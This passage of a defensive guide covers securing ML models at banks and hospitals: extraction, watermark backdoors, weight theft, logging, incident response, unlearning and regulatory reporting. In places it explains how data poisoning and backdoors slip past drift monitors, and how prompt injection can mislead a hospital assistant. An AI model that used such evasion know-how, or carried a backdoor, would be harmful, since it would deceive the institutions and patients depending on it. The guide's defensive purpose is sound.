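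Extraction detection looks for queries that don't resemble ordinary use, such as scans from many different machines or inputs clustered near the decision boundary. Attackers can hide these among normal requests. The Hacker News reports that one reseller network ran over 20,000 accounts at once and mixed extraction queries with unrelated traffic. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organization instead of banning them individually, and can require users to verify their identity. A fraud-score supplier could similarly total queries by payment card, company owner or network address before applying its limits.

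A watermark is a hidden feature that lets an owner recognize a copy. The X-ray supplier could train its classifier to give chosen answers, each "urgent" or "routine", to 30 meaningless patterns that no scanner would produce. An unrelated model with an even chance of matching each answer would match all 30 about once in a billion tries, so a full match is good evidence against someone who stole the weights. The watermark is less useful against extraction, because a copy trained only on ordinary scans may never learn the patterns.

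A watermark of this kind is also a backdoor. The supplier should tell the security reviewer about it so that the backdoor tests don't raise a false alarm, and should make sure the patterns can't affect a patient. The bank shouldn't put one in the fraud scorer, because a thief who learned the secret payments might get them approved.

Query controls don't protect the model if an intruder can download its weights from the registry. The owner should encrypt stored weights, give the key only to the servers that run the model, and log every use of it. Limiting outgoing traffic slows the copying of a 140 GB language model enough to give staff time to notice a theft, but it does little for a 270 MB X-ray classifier, which fits in a few large email attachments. If the classifier runs on a hospital's own computers, the hospital's administrators can probably copy it whatever the supplier does, so the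 supplier also has to rely on its contract with the hospital.

### When a model counts as personal data in Europe

European privacy law applies to a trained model if the model itself contains personal data, but the authorities have not always agreed on when it does. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights record only relationships between fragments of text.

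The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a more cautious view in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. It says that authorities should decide case by case and can't assume a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model is anonymous only if it is very unlikely that anyone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, or obtain such data through queries, even by accident. The authority must consider all the means that the owner or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

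Whether a model is anonymous therefore depends on who can access it as well as on its weights. A model kept inside a hospital is exposed to fewer people, with fewer tools, than one on a public hub, which anyone with the skill can attack. A hospital that concludes its internal model is anonymous has to reassess that conclusion before sharing the weights with a university.

The Board expects evidence, and authorities can look at how the developer chose and reduced the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood tests for membership inference, inversion and memorization. An authority may conclude that an owner who can't document effective measures has failed to meet its duty of accountability. The low-false-positive test results described above are useful here if the hospital records which attacks it tried and when, because a result from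 2024 is weak evidence of protection against an attack published in 2026.

If the model isn't anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis for keeping and using it, including old copies in backups. Deleting the original patient records doesn't necessarily make the model anonymous, because an attacker may still be able to recover some of their contents from the weights.

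## Detecting and responding to a compromised model

Some attacks will get past every control described so far. A bank that discovers tampering in its fraud-scoring model has to work out when the tampering began, which payments it affected and which version of the model to trust instead. The bank can do this only if it was already keeping the necessary records.

### What to log and how long to keep it

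| Record | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model version and a hash of the loaded files | Check whether the approved model was the one running |
| Inputs, or a digest (hash) of each | Rescore a decision, or confirm which record the model scored |
| Outputs and the threshold in force | Find the decisions that a trusted model would have made differently |
| Tool calls, with the values sent | See what a deceived assistant did |
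| Staff overrides | Find cases where people disagreed with the model |
| Later outcomes, such as disputes and diagnoses | Count what the model missed |

The server should itself calculate the model file's hash each time it loads the model, because the registry may still list the approved version after an intruder has swapped the file.

The logs need separate storage where the pipeline's accounts can add entries but can't change or delete them. In the second LiteLLM compromise, the attacker used a stolen token to delete logs.

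A log of full inputs is also a second copy of customers' or patients' records, which an intruder could steal. European privacy law bars organizations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires. Keeping only digests (hashes of the inputs) reduces the risk, but nobody can rerun the model on a digest. An intruder may also still recover the data, for example by hashing every possible card number until one matches. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

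The bank should set the retention period by how long an attack could take to surface. If customers have 120 days to dispute a payment but the bank deletes inputs after 90, it can't rescore payments disputed after day 90. It could keep full inputs for 180 days with tightly restricted access, then keep only the version, digest, output and outcome. At 2 KB per payment and 120,000 payments a day, 180 days of inputs take up about 43 GB, so the main drawback is the privacy risk. A hospital's image archive already holds its X-rays, so the log needs only each scan's identifier and hash.

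### Why drift monitors miss a backdoor

Drift monitors compare recent data with a reference period. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI), which sorts values into bands:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the share of cases in band i during the reference period, and aᵢ is the share now. Many banks investigate when the index exceeds 0.1.

If a holiday sale raises the share of payments over $200 from 20% to 40%, the index with two bands is about 0.20, and the monitor raises an alarm. Now suppose 1% of payments normally score above the blocking threshold, and a fraud ring uses a backdoor to make 40 of the day's 120,000 payments score below it instead of above. The share above the threshold falls to 0.967%, and the index is about 0.00001. It would have to be almost 9,000 times larger to raise an alarm.

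Cardholders will eventually report the fraudulent payments the model missed, but their reports arrive late. Over nine days the ring makes 360 payments. If cardholders have reported 5% of them by then, the bank has 18 extra disputes. If the bank normally gets 180 disputes over missed fraud in nine days, that number would vary by about 13 by chance, so 18 more might not attract attention.

Labels for the X-ray classifier usually come sooner, because a radiologist reads every scan regardless of its place in the list. The hospital can check each day how many scans the classifier rated normal turned out to be urgent. But if the radiologist also misses a tumor, the hospital may not discover the error until the patient returns months later.

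The bank can look for narrow attacks by running a second model on the same payments and grouping the two models' disagreements by merchant, device and account age. Forty disagreements are easy to miss among 120,000 payments but stand out when they all involve one merchant. The second model adds computing costs, and the check fails if both models learned from the same poisoned data.

The 2026 laboratory results for MOAT and activation probes, described earlier, suggest that monitoring a model while it runs can also work. Researchers supplied the attacks in both cases, so neither result shows how long a tampered model would run unnoticed at a bank.

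Past incidents suggest detection can be slow. The two nullifAI models that researchers reported in February 2025 had apparently been online for more than eight months. In the second LiteLLM compromise, the attacker had access for 11 days before the malicious release. These cases involved harmful files and stolen credentials, which are probably easier to detect than a model that produces a few wrong scores.

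### Containing the model and preserving evidence

The bank should contain the model first, then preserve the evidence and switch to a fallback it trusts. Finding the cause, repairing the model and reviewing past decisions can take weeks.

Containment means stopping the suspect model from making decisions and stopping automatic retraining, which could carry the damage into the next version. The bank should also revoke any credentials the intruder may have used. Staff should turn off the hospital assistant's tools even if they leave the summaries running.

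Restarting the server or deleting the compromised model file can destroy evidence, particularly if the intruder changed only the copy of the model in memory. The bank can route payments to another server and leave the suspect one running, cut off from the network, until investigators have copied its memory and disk. Investigators also need the model registry's history, the logs and the training data as it stood at each release, so the bank has to suspend any scheduled deletion of these records.

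The investigators should then compare the running model's hash with the signed manifest. If the hashes differ, someone changed the model after approval, and the approved file is probably safe to reload once the bank has closed the intruder's way in. If they match, the model was probably compromised during training or through its data, and older versions may have the same problem.

### When a hospital can't switch a model off

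A bank without its fraud-scoring model can fall back on simple rules and hold doubtful payments for a few hours, but a hospital may not be able to delay care in the same way. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) lists delayed diagnosis and treatment among the harms of cyber incidents, and cites a 2020 ransomware attack that forced a German hospital to divert patients. Attackers caused that outage, but withdrawing a tool that staff depend on can also cause delays.

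Suppose a hospital's X-rays wait ten hours on average when radiologists read them in order of arrival, but a classifier gets urgent ones read within an hour. If tampering sends one urgent scan in 50 to the end of the list, where it waits 20 hours, the average wait for an urgent scan is about 1.4 hours, compared with ten if the hospital switches the classifier off.

The average wait does not reflect the harm to patients whose scans go to the end of the queue, and the hospital seldom knows how many there are. The hospital could keep using the classifier's urgent flags and have trained staff briefly check every scan it rates normal. If the classifier flags 30 of 600 scans a day, checking the rest at a minute each takes nine and a half hours of staff time. That may be manageable for a week, especially if the hospital has practiced it. But if the model's files may contain hostile code, the hospital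 has to disconnect the classifier and accept the delay.

### Why an older version may be no safer

A bank whose fraud model has been poisoned needs to return to a version trained before the first poisoned record entered the data. If a fraud ring's payments entered the training data six weeks ago, every weekly version since then may have learned from them, including last week's. The bank can identify a clean version only if it recorded which data trained each one. A version that old will also miss newer kinds of fraud, so the bank may need temporary rules alongside it.

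Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that retraining on the same data can put the trigger back into the new model if the defender hasn't found all the poisoned records. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that unlearning gets harder when the defender has identified a smaller fraction of the manipulated records.

The earlier example of 200 ring payments shows how much this matters. The pattern had only 10 other payments, 8 of them fraudulent, so its apparent fraud rate after a partial cleanup is:

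8 / (10 + 200 × (1 − γ))

If the bank finds and removes 75% of the ring's payments, the pattern's fraud rate is still only 13%, compared with 80% in clean data. Removing 95% raises the rate to only 40%. The bank should remove whole suspect groups, such as every account that shares a device with the ring, even though this will also remove some genuine payments.

### How far to rely on machine unlearning

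Machine unlearning changes a trained model to remove the influence of chosen records. According to *Delta-Influence* (2024), the changed model is ideally equivalent to one retrained from scratch without them. Unlearning appeals most to owners of models that are too expensive to retrain.

Unlearning can work poorly even when the defender knows exactly which records are poisoned. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on an image model under those conditions and found that their success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack. One method, PGU, preserved the model's accuracy when it had to remove 2,500 mislabelled images, but not when it had to remove 5,000.

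Schoepf and Foster designed their method for defenders who have found only some of the poisoned data. Its average loss of accuracy was 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. This is a useful improvement, but a small loss of accuracy doesn't show that the method removed the backdoor.

Attackers can also exploit unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes attacks in which removing certain training records activates a dormant backdoor. An organization that unlearns records on request should therefore test the changed model as it would a new release.

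Unlearning offers little for the fraud scorer because the bank retrains it every week anyway. The hospital can't retrain its language model, but it can discard its own fine-tuning and start again from the original developer's weights. Unlearning makes sense mainly as a temporary measure when neither option is available and the defender knows the trigger well enough to test for it. If the trigger is unknown, the backdoor detectors described earlier can't show that unlearning worked.

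### Reviewing nine days of payments

Suppose the bank finds the tampered fraud scorer after nine days. At 120,000 payments a day, it has 9 × 120,000 = 1,080,000 decisions to rescore. A trusted version that scores 100 payments a second can do this in three hours. If its decisions differ from the tampered version's on 0.4% of payments, 4,320 cases need human review. At ten minutes each, that takes 720 hours, or nine working days for ten people.

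Many of these disagreements may be unrelated to the attack, because two clean versions also disagree sometimes. If the usual rate is 0.3%, about 3,240 of the cases are ordinary differences. Reviewers should start with payments that the tampered version approved and the trusted one would decline, and group them by merchant and account, which should make the ring's 360 payments easier to spot. They should then look at payments the tampered version wrongly declined, since those customers may need an apology or compensation.

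Rescoring misses any payment that both versions got wrong. The bank could check a random sample of 300 from the 1,075,680 decisions on which the versions agree, but finding no errors would show only, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 1% were wrong. That could still be more than 10,000 payments. The bank will learn more by searching all the payments for devices, addresses and recipients that appear in the confirmed cases.

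The bank should also keep the nine days' outcomes out of training until the review ends, because they may include the ring's undisputed payments.

A hospital's review depends on what its compromised model did. If the model prioritized X-rays, radiologists have already read them, so the hospital needs to find urgent scans that waited too long and check on those patients. If the model was an assistant that summarized patient records, staff can use ordinary code to compare the allergies and medicines in each summary with the patient's record, and then examine every tool call.

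### Reporting deadlines

Reporting deadlines can pass long before the review ends. The table covers the US bank incident rule, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) for financial companies, the US health privacy law HIPAA, and the FDA's device reporting rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Do wrong outputs count without a data breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US bank incident rule | Actual harm to a system or its data that materially disrupts or degrades the bank's business, or is reasonably likely to | 36 hours after the bank determines this | Yes, if the effect is material |
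| DORA | An incident that affects critical services and meets the tests for a "major" incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying it as major, and normally within 24 hours of becoming aware of it | Yes, if it meets the tests |
| HIPAA | Impermissible use or disclosure of unsecured patient information | 60 days after discovery | No |
| FDA, manufacturers | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 calendar days, or 5 work days in urgent cases | Yes |
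| FDA, hospitals | A device-related death or serious injury | 10 work days | Only after a death or serious injury |

*Computer-Security Incident Notification Requirements for Banking Organizations and Their Bank Service Providers* (2021), the US bank rule from the OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, covers harm to the integrity of a system "from whatever cause", so a tampered model can qualify. However, none of its seven examples describes a model giving wrong answers, and most involve outages or malware. If the ring's 360 payments averaged $200, the $72,000 it took is probably not material to a large bank, but taking the scorer offline and halting card payments for a day could be. The regulators encourage banks to contact them when unsure, and generally don't expect to penalize a mistaken notification.

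DORA's tests for a major incident are more specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident that affects critical services is major if it involves successful, malicious and unauthorized access that may result in data losses. "Data losses" includes unauthorized changes that make data inaccurate, so an intruder swapping the model's weights could meet this test even if nothing leaks.

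The ring poisoned the data through its own accounts without breaking into anything, so the incident is major only if it crosses two of the regulation's other thresholds, such as lasting more than 24 hours, affecting more than 10% of daily transactions or costing more than €100,000. If a European bank lost €72,000 and paid €60 an hour in overtime for the 720-hour review, the total cost would be €115,200. Together with the nine-day duration, that would make the incident major. A bank must also combine incidents that recur within six months from the same apparent cause, so a series of small poisoning attacks could together qualify as major.

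The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the deadlines for reporting major incidents. If a bank learns of the tampering at 9 a.m. on Monday and classifies it as major at 3 p.m., the first notice is due by 7 p.m. The four-hour limit after classification applies even if the bank takes more than 24 hours to classify the incident. An intermediate report is due within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within a month of the latest intermediate report. If a deadline falls on a weekend, other financial companies can sometimes wait until noon on the next working day, but banks can't for the first notice or the intermediate report. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*, the Digital Omnibus proposal would let companies file cyber incident reports under several EU laws through a single entry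 point.

Under HIPAA, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification in the Case of Breach of Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2020) defines a breach as acquiring, accessing, using or disclosing patient information in a way that the privacy rules don't permit and that compromises its security or privacy. If an assistant sends one patient's letter to another, that is probably a breach, but a tampered classifier ranking a scan wrongly doesn't seem to be one.

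HHS, the US health department, presumes that an impermissible disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital must notify the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affects 500 or more people, the hospital must also notify HHS within the same period. It can report smaller breaches to HHS up to 60 days after the end of the calendar year.

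The FDA's rules matter most for the X-ray classifier if it legally counts as a medical device. Under eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the supplier must report a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody has been hurt. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, the shorter deadline of five work days applies when the FDA asks for it or when the supplier has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives no separate advice on reporting, so the supplier has to apply these general rules.

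Hospitals have narrower reporting duties than manufacturers. They must report a suspected device-related death to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and a serious injury to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if they don't know who made the device. They don't have to report a malfunction that hurt nobody. A hospital that finds tampering should tell the manufacturer anyway, because other hospitals may be running the same classifier, and the manufacturer's reporting period starts when it learns of the problem.

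## Showing regulators in finance and healthcare that a model is secure

Bank examiners, FDA reviewers and auditors can ask banks, hospitals and device makers to prove that they secured a model, even if no one has attacked it. Each kind of reviewer works from different rules.

Some of these rules are law, while others are guidance describing practices that a regulator considers sound, usually with room for organizations to choose another approach. Drafts and proposals are not binding but can become final, so a reviewer should check their status before relying on them and record the date of the check.

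None of the rules leads to a certificate that a model is free of tampering. An organization can only show what it did and what it found. Most of that evidence should already exist in the inventory, the threat model, the release gate's signed reports and the logs.

### What SR 26-2 changed for bank models

The main US guidance on bank models is SR 26-2, cited earlier for its definition of validation. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued it on April 17, 2026. The OCC supervises national banks, and the FDIC supervises many state banks. SR 26-2 replaced SR 11-7, which banks had followed since 2011. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the notice to national banks, also withdrew an examiners' handbook on models and 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

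The SR 26-2 guidance isn't binding, and the agencies state that ignoring it "will not result in supervisory criticism". They can still act, under a footnote, if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models may need it too.

The guidance covers fraud-scoring models and credit models. It excludes generative AI and agents, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving". Each bank is left to choose its own controls for them. The guidance also excludes fixed rules that don't use statistics, such as a temporary block on gift card purchases from new accounts.

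SR 26-2 never mentions attackers, tampering or cybersecurity. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies define model risk as the potential for financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. A poisoned fraud scorer can cause that harm, so a bank can reasonably treat poisoning as a model risk, but nothing in the guidance prompts a validator to look for it.

A bank can still use parts of the guidance to present security evidence. The agencies recommend "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get changes made. A security reviewer's written objection, kept with the model owner's response, is good evidence of effective challenge.

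The agencies also recommend looking at risks that several models share, such as reliance on the same data. If the fraud scorer and a credit model both learn from the same payment records, one poisoning campaign could damage both. An inventory that links each model to its datasets would show the connection.

The agencies accept that a bank may never see a vendor model's code or data, but they still expect the bank to assess the model. The bank can show them the results of its fixed test set and its record of the vendor's changes. If an urgent need led the bank to use a model before validation ended, it should also keep the record of the temporary limits and when they expired.

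### How the agencies followed up on generative AI

When the agencies issued SR 26-2, they planned a formal request for information about banks' use of AI, including generative models and agents. By June 2026, examiners from the OCC and the Federal Reserve were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending, identity checks and sanctions screening, according to CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The examiners also asked about vendors and "kill switches".

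*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by October all three agencies were asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and none of the agencies confirmed either report.

The OCC announced a framework for its examiners on November 4 in *Super Intelligence* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the current administration's name for artificial intelligence, so the framework covers ordinary chatbots as well as advanced agents. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) describes the OCC as the first federal bank regulator to publish a framework specifically for AI.

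The OCC's framework creates no new requirements. According to Crowell & Moring's *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. Mayer Brown points out that the framework mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. National banks should still read it because their examiners will be reading it.

The framework ties the strength of controls to the harm a system could do. In an example from OCC (2026), a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts. The illustrative top tier includes autonomous payment agents, real-time credit decisions and the release of payments held for suspected fraud. Internal summaries for credit memos are two tiers lower if a person must approve them. A bank's version of the hospital assistant could therefore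 start in the third tier and move up once it can open payment requests.

Unlike SR 26-2, the framework covers attacks on models. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* reports that the framework names prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leaks of sensitive information. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) adds that examiners may count an agent's permissions as part of what an attacker can exploit. The framework also suggests monitoring for rare events that could cause serious harm, which is useful because backdoors and narrow poisoning don't show up in averages.

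For an assistant, the most useful evidence is a list of the tools and values it is permitted to use, alongside a log of what it did. Crowell & Moring notes that examiners may treat activity outside an approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. The firm adds that examiners may also ask whether human approval is more than "a nominal click". A bank could test this by planting 50 harmless false payment requests. If its approvers caught 46, that result would be much better evidence than a written approval policy alone.

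SR 26-2 covers the fraud scorer but doesn't address attackers, while the OCC considers its framework "more applicable" to generative AI and agents. A bank can close this gap by applying the OCC's list of attacks to all its models.

Examiners also have less power to require a fix than before. Their usual tool is a "matter requiring attention", a formal finding that the bank has to address. Crowell & Moring explains that since November 2, 2026, OCC and FDIC examiners can issue one only for an actual violation of banking-related law or for an imprudent practice that meets criteria for material financial risk. The theft of $72,000 over nine days in the earlier example of a tampered fraud scorer might not meet those criteria at a large bank. A weakness that could allow much larger thefts might meet them before anyone exploited it.

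### Security rules that still bind US banks

Banks' general security duties apply to models too. Under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, the three agencies issued enforceable information security guidelines. A bank must have a written security program, assess the risks to customer information, test its main controls and require its service providers to protect that information. Someone independent of the people who develop or maintain the program must run or review those tests.

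The risk assessment has to consider threats that could alter customer information as well as disclose or destroy it. An employee who changes dispute outcomes to mislead the fraud scorer is such a threat, and the bank can show regulators its log of every changed label and who changed it. A fraud ring that makes real payments from its own accounts fits the guidelines less well, because the bank's records of those payments are accurate.

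New York's Department of Financial Services has a binding cybersecurity regulation for the banks, insurers and other financial companies it licenses. Its requirements include annual penetration tests, in which authorized testers try to break in, and a yearly filing in which senior executives certify compliance or admit shortfalls. A company can include its model registry and training platform in the tests.

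In October 2024 the department sent these companies a letter that explained how the regulation applies to AI but created no new duties. Much of it concerns criminals who use AI, for example to imitate a customer's voice, but it also covers the theft of customer information from AI systems and weaknesses at vendors. It advises companies to watch for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract customer information. A bank or insurer can respond with its query logs and limits and the results of its membership inference tests.

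According to Crowell & Moring, a May 2026 advisory from the department suggested extra testing and human oversight of AI-written code before it enters production. That advice also applies to training scripts and loading code, and the release gate's approval record would list who checked them.

### DORA, the UK and Singapore

DORA has applied to most financial companies in the European Union since January 2025. A bank remains responsible under it for its technology, even when a vendor runs that technology. The bank must keep a register of its technology contracts, assess a vendor before signing, and include certain terms in the contract.

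If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must give the bank the right to inspect and audit the vendor, and the bank needs an exit plan. A European bank that rents its fraud scorer should therefore have the register entry, the signed contract and a record of testing the exit plan. An audit won't necessarily reveal a backdoor, since the auditor may have no better way of finding one than the vendor does.

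DORA also requires most companies to test the systems behind critical functions at least once a year. Regulators select some larger firms for an authorized mock attack on live systems, normally every three years. A bank preparing for one could ask the testers to try to influence the fraud scorer's labels as well as break into its servers.

In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 plays a similar role to SR 26-2. It took effect in May 2024 and sets expectations for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. It covers AI and vendor models but mainly concerns whether models are sound and well governed. The government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, gives better guidance on attacks. Its 13 principles range from secure design to the disposal of old data and models.

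UK banks must also keep disruption to important services within limits they set themselves. Khaleej Times reported in October 2026 that the Bank of England and the European Central Bank were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans because of advances in AI. A bank could show regulators the record of a drill in which it replaced the fraud scorer with its last trusted version. If the switch took 40 minutes and the bank's limit for interrupted card payments is two hours, the record is direct evidence that the plan works.

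The Monetary Authority of Singapore has binding rules on technology risk and basic cybersecurity, along with more detailed guidelines. In November 2025 it proposed guidelines on AI for all financial institutions, covering generative models and agents. It would expect institutions to keep an inventory of their AI, assess the risk of each use, and have controls over the whole model lifecycle, including cybersecurity. Institutions would have a 12-month transition period after the final version is issued. A bank in Singapore can prepare with the same inventory and tiering it uses elsewhere.

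### What US law requires of device makers

In healthcare, the company that makes a device and the hospital that uses it have different duties. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets requirements for anyone who applies to the FDA to market a "cyber device". It has covered new applications since March 2023, and it covers an older device if a change requires the manufacturer to apply again.

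A cyber device contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA broadly interprets the ability to connect, including through a USB port used only for servicing or in ways the manufacturer never intended. An X-ray classifier that receives scans over a hospital network almost certainly qualifies. A hospital assistant that only summarizes letters may not be a medical device at all, in which case section 524B doesn't apply.

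The manufacturer must give the FDA a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including a way for outsiders to report them. It must also provide a software bill of materials and have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems, such as update servers, are secure.

The law requires the manufacturer to provide updates on a regular cycle that it can justify for known vulnerabilities that are unacceptable but don't cause uncontrolled risk. If a critical vulnerability could cause uncontrolled risk, the manufacturer must provide a fix as soon as possible. The FDA contrasts a connected thermometer with a surgical robot, which could do much more harm if it failed and so may warrant a shorter cycle. It adds that an attacker could use even the thermometer to reach other devices.

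These duties fit ordinary software better than model weights. The required bill of materials covers commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, so a supplier might argue that it can list PyTorch and leave out the base model it downloaded. The FDA describes a patch as a change to device code, but repairing a backdoored classifier means replacing its weights. The X-ray supplier should still list the base model and plan how to replace the weights in an emergency, since a backdoor could hurt patients as easily as a flaw in the code.

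The FDA's current cybersecurity guidance dates from February 3, 2026, and replaced a version from June 2025. It explains how to meet section 524B and recommends practices for other devices that contain software. The guidance isn't binding, so a supplier can use another approach that satisfies the law.

The management plan the FDA recommends lists who is responsible, which sources they monitor for new vulnerabilities, the testing schedule and how quickly updates reach devices. Suppose the X-ray supplier releases an urgent fix, and a week later 70 of its 120 hospitals have installed it while 50 still have the vulnerable version. The FDA recommends assessing the risk separately for each version in use, so the supplier needs to know which version each hospital has.

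Hospitals can use the same guidance to check what a supplier can provide before they buy a device. The FDA recommends that manufacturers give users a machine-readable bill of materials, instructions for getting genuine updates, a description of the device's logs and backups, and the date when support ends. The risk to the hospital will probably grow after that date, because new flaws may go unfixed.

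### The FDA's draft on AI devices

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices directly addresses attacks on models. The FDA marked it "Not for Implementation" and asked for comments, so a supplier should look for a final version before applying. The draft gives seven examples of risks that an attacker could create or worsen. The table pairs them with evidence from the X-ray supplier.

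| Risk in the draft | What an attacker might do | Evidence the supplier could provide |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Add false or altered training data | Dataset hashes, source approvals and label audits |
| Model inversion or stealing | Infer details of the model or copy it | Query limits and results of extraction tests |
| Model evasion | Alter a scan to get a wrong answer | Tests on altered scans, and authentication of incoming files |
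| Data leakage | Reach training data or patients' scans | Access records, encryption and membership inference tests |
| Overfitting | Make the model fit its training data too closely | Results on scans from hospitals that supplied no training data |
| Model bias | Make the model worse for some patients, or add a backdoor | Missed findings by patient group, and backdoor tests |
| Performance drift | Change the inputs gradually | Comparison with the last version a person reviewed |

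Overfitting, bias and drift usually happen without an attacker, but including them helps because it makes the supplier consider whether someone could have caused a fault that looks accidental. The draft mentions backdoors only as a way to trigger biased behavior, so a supplier skimming the list could miss them. The list also omits prompt injection, although its seven risks are only examples.

Under the draft, the supplier should explain how its security tests address the risks to the model. The tests should include at least penetration testing and fuzz testing, which sends a program malformed inputs to see whether it crashes or misbehaves. A fuzz test might reveal that a scan file that misstates its image size crashes the classifier. It probably won't find a backdoor, because the scan that triggers a backdoor can be a valid file. Penetration testers could find a way to replace the weights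 in storage, but they would need different methods to tell whether the weights were already compromised.

Some of the controls the FDA suggests are sensible. To counter poisoning, it proposes validating and authenticating data, looking for anomalies and using hashes. To counter evasion, it proposes checking that inputs have the expected form and using adversarial training. It warns that adversarial training can lower accuracy and asks suppliers to explain how they handled the trade-off.

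Other suggestions are less suited to the threats they are meant to control. The draft lists adversarial training as a control for poisoning, but teaching a model to resist altered scans doesn't correct false labels in its training set. It also lists watermarking among the controls for forged data that causes overfitting or bias, but a watermark doesn't stop false data. A supplier that adopted every suggestion could still have a poisoned classifier, so it should match each control to an entry in its threat model.

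The requirements for monitoring after release are also weaker than the draft's emphasis might suggest. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already sold. The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan in these applications. The manufacturer can include one voluntarily, and a hospital can ask for one in the contract.

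### Preapproved changes and AAMI CR515

A manufacturer that retrains a model may need the FDA's permission for the new version. To avoid applying each time, it can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan in advance. The law allows for such plans, but the FDA's guidance on writing them for AI, reissued in August 2025, isn't binding. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

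Suppose the X-ray supplier's approved plan allows retraining every quarter on scans from 12 named hospitals, provided the new version misses no more than 8% of urgent findings. The supplier doesn't have to apply again to release a version that meets the plan. Adding scans from a thirteenth hospital would fall outside the plan, so the supplier would have to consider whether it needs a new application.

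The supplier's staff, and anyone who steals the plan, can also see from it which changes will avoid a new FDA review. An attacker who got altered scans into one hospital's feed could affect patients through an approved update if missed findings stayed at or below 8%. The supplier should therefore include its data checks, backdoor tests and release gate in the plan's testing procedure. The gate's signed report for each version would then show that the supplier followed the plan and checked for tampering.

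The supplier may also want to cite CR515, a voluntary consensus report on security for machine learning devices. It comes from AAMI, a US organization that writes standards for medical technology, but a consensus report doesn't go through the full approval process for a standard. The FDA keeps a public database of standards it recognizes, and the supplier should check it before relying on any AAMI document in an application. Even for a recognized standard, the FDA recommends attaching supporting documents to a claim of conformity, so the supplier still needs its test results.

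### What hospitals have to show

The HIPAA Security Rule, the main US security law for hospitals, applies to most healthcare providers, health insurers and the companies that handle patient information for them. It requires them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of electronic patient information, assess the risks to it, control access to it and record activity in the systems that hold it. They must keep the required documentation for six years.

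The rule clearly covers the hospital assistant, because the assistant reads patient records and can send information elsewhere. The hospital's risk analysis should include the risk that a letter tricks the assistant into revealing another patient's record. Evidence would include the assistant's narrow permissions, its tool-call logs and the results of tests in which attackers adapted to the defenses. If a vendor processes the records, the hospital also needs a contract that requires the vendor to protect them.

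HIPAA's integrity requirement is harder to apply to a model's output. If an attacker makes the assistant drop a penicillin allergy from a summary and staff save the summary in the patient's record, the attacker has probably caused an improper change to patient information. If an attacker tampers with the X-ray classifier so that it ranks scans in the wrong order, the scans are still intact, so HIPAA gives the hospital a weaker reason to test for that attack, even though it could do more harm.

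In January 2025, HHS published a proposal for a stricter Security Rule. It would require an inventory of technology, multi-factor authentication, encryption with limited exceptions, vulnerability scans every six months and penetration tests every year. In its explanation, HHS told hospitals to consider AI tools that handle patient information in their inventories and risk analyses. The proposal has no legal force unless HHS issues a final rule. A hospital that already includes models in its inventory would have less to do under a final rule, and most of the proposed controls are worth adopting anyway.

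### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is the only binding law discussed here that names attacks on machine learning. It applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems, meaning organizations that develop these systems, or have them developed, and then sell or use them under their own name. A bank that builds its own credit model is therefore a provider, but a hospital that buys a classifier normally isn't.

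Providers must maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Where appropriate, they need measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. If a system keeps learning after release, they must also reduce the risk that its own biased outputs distort what it learns later.

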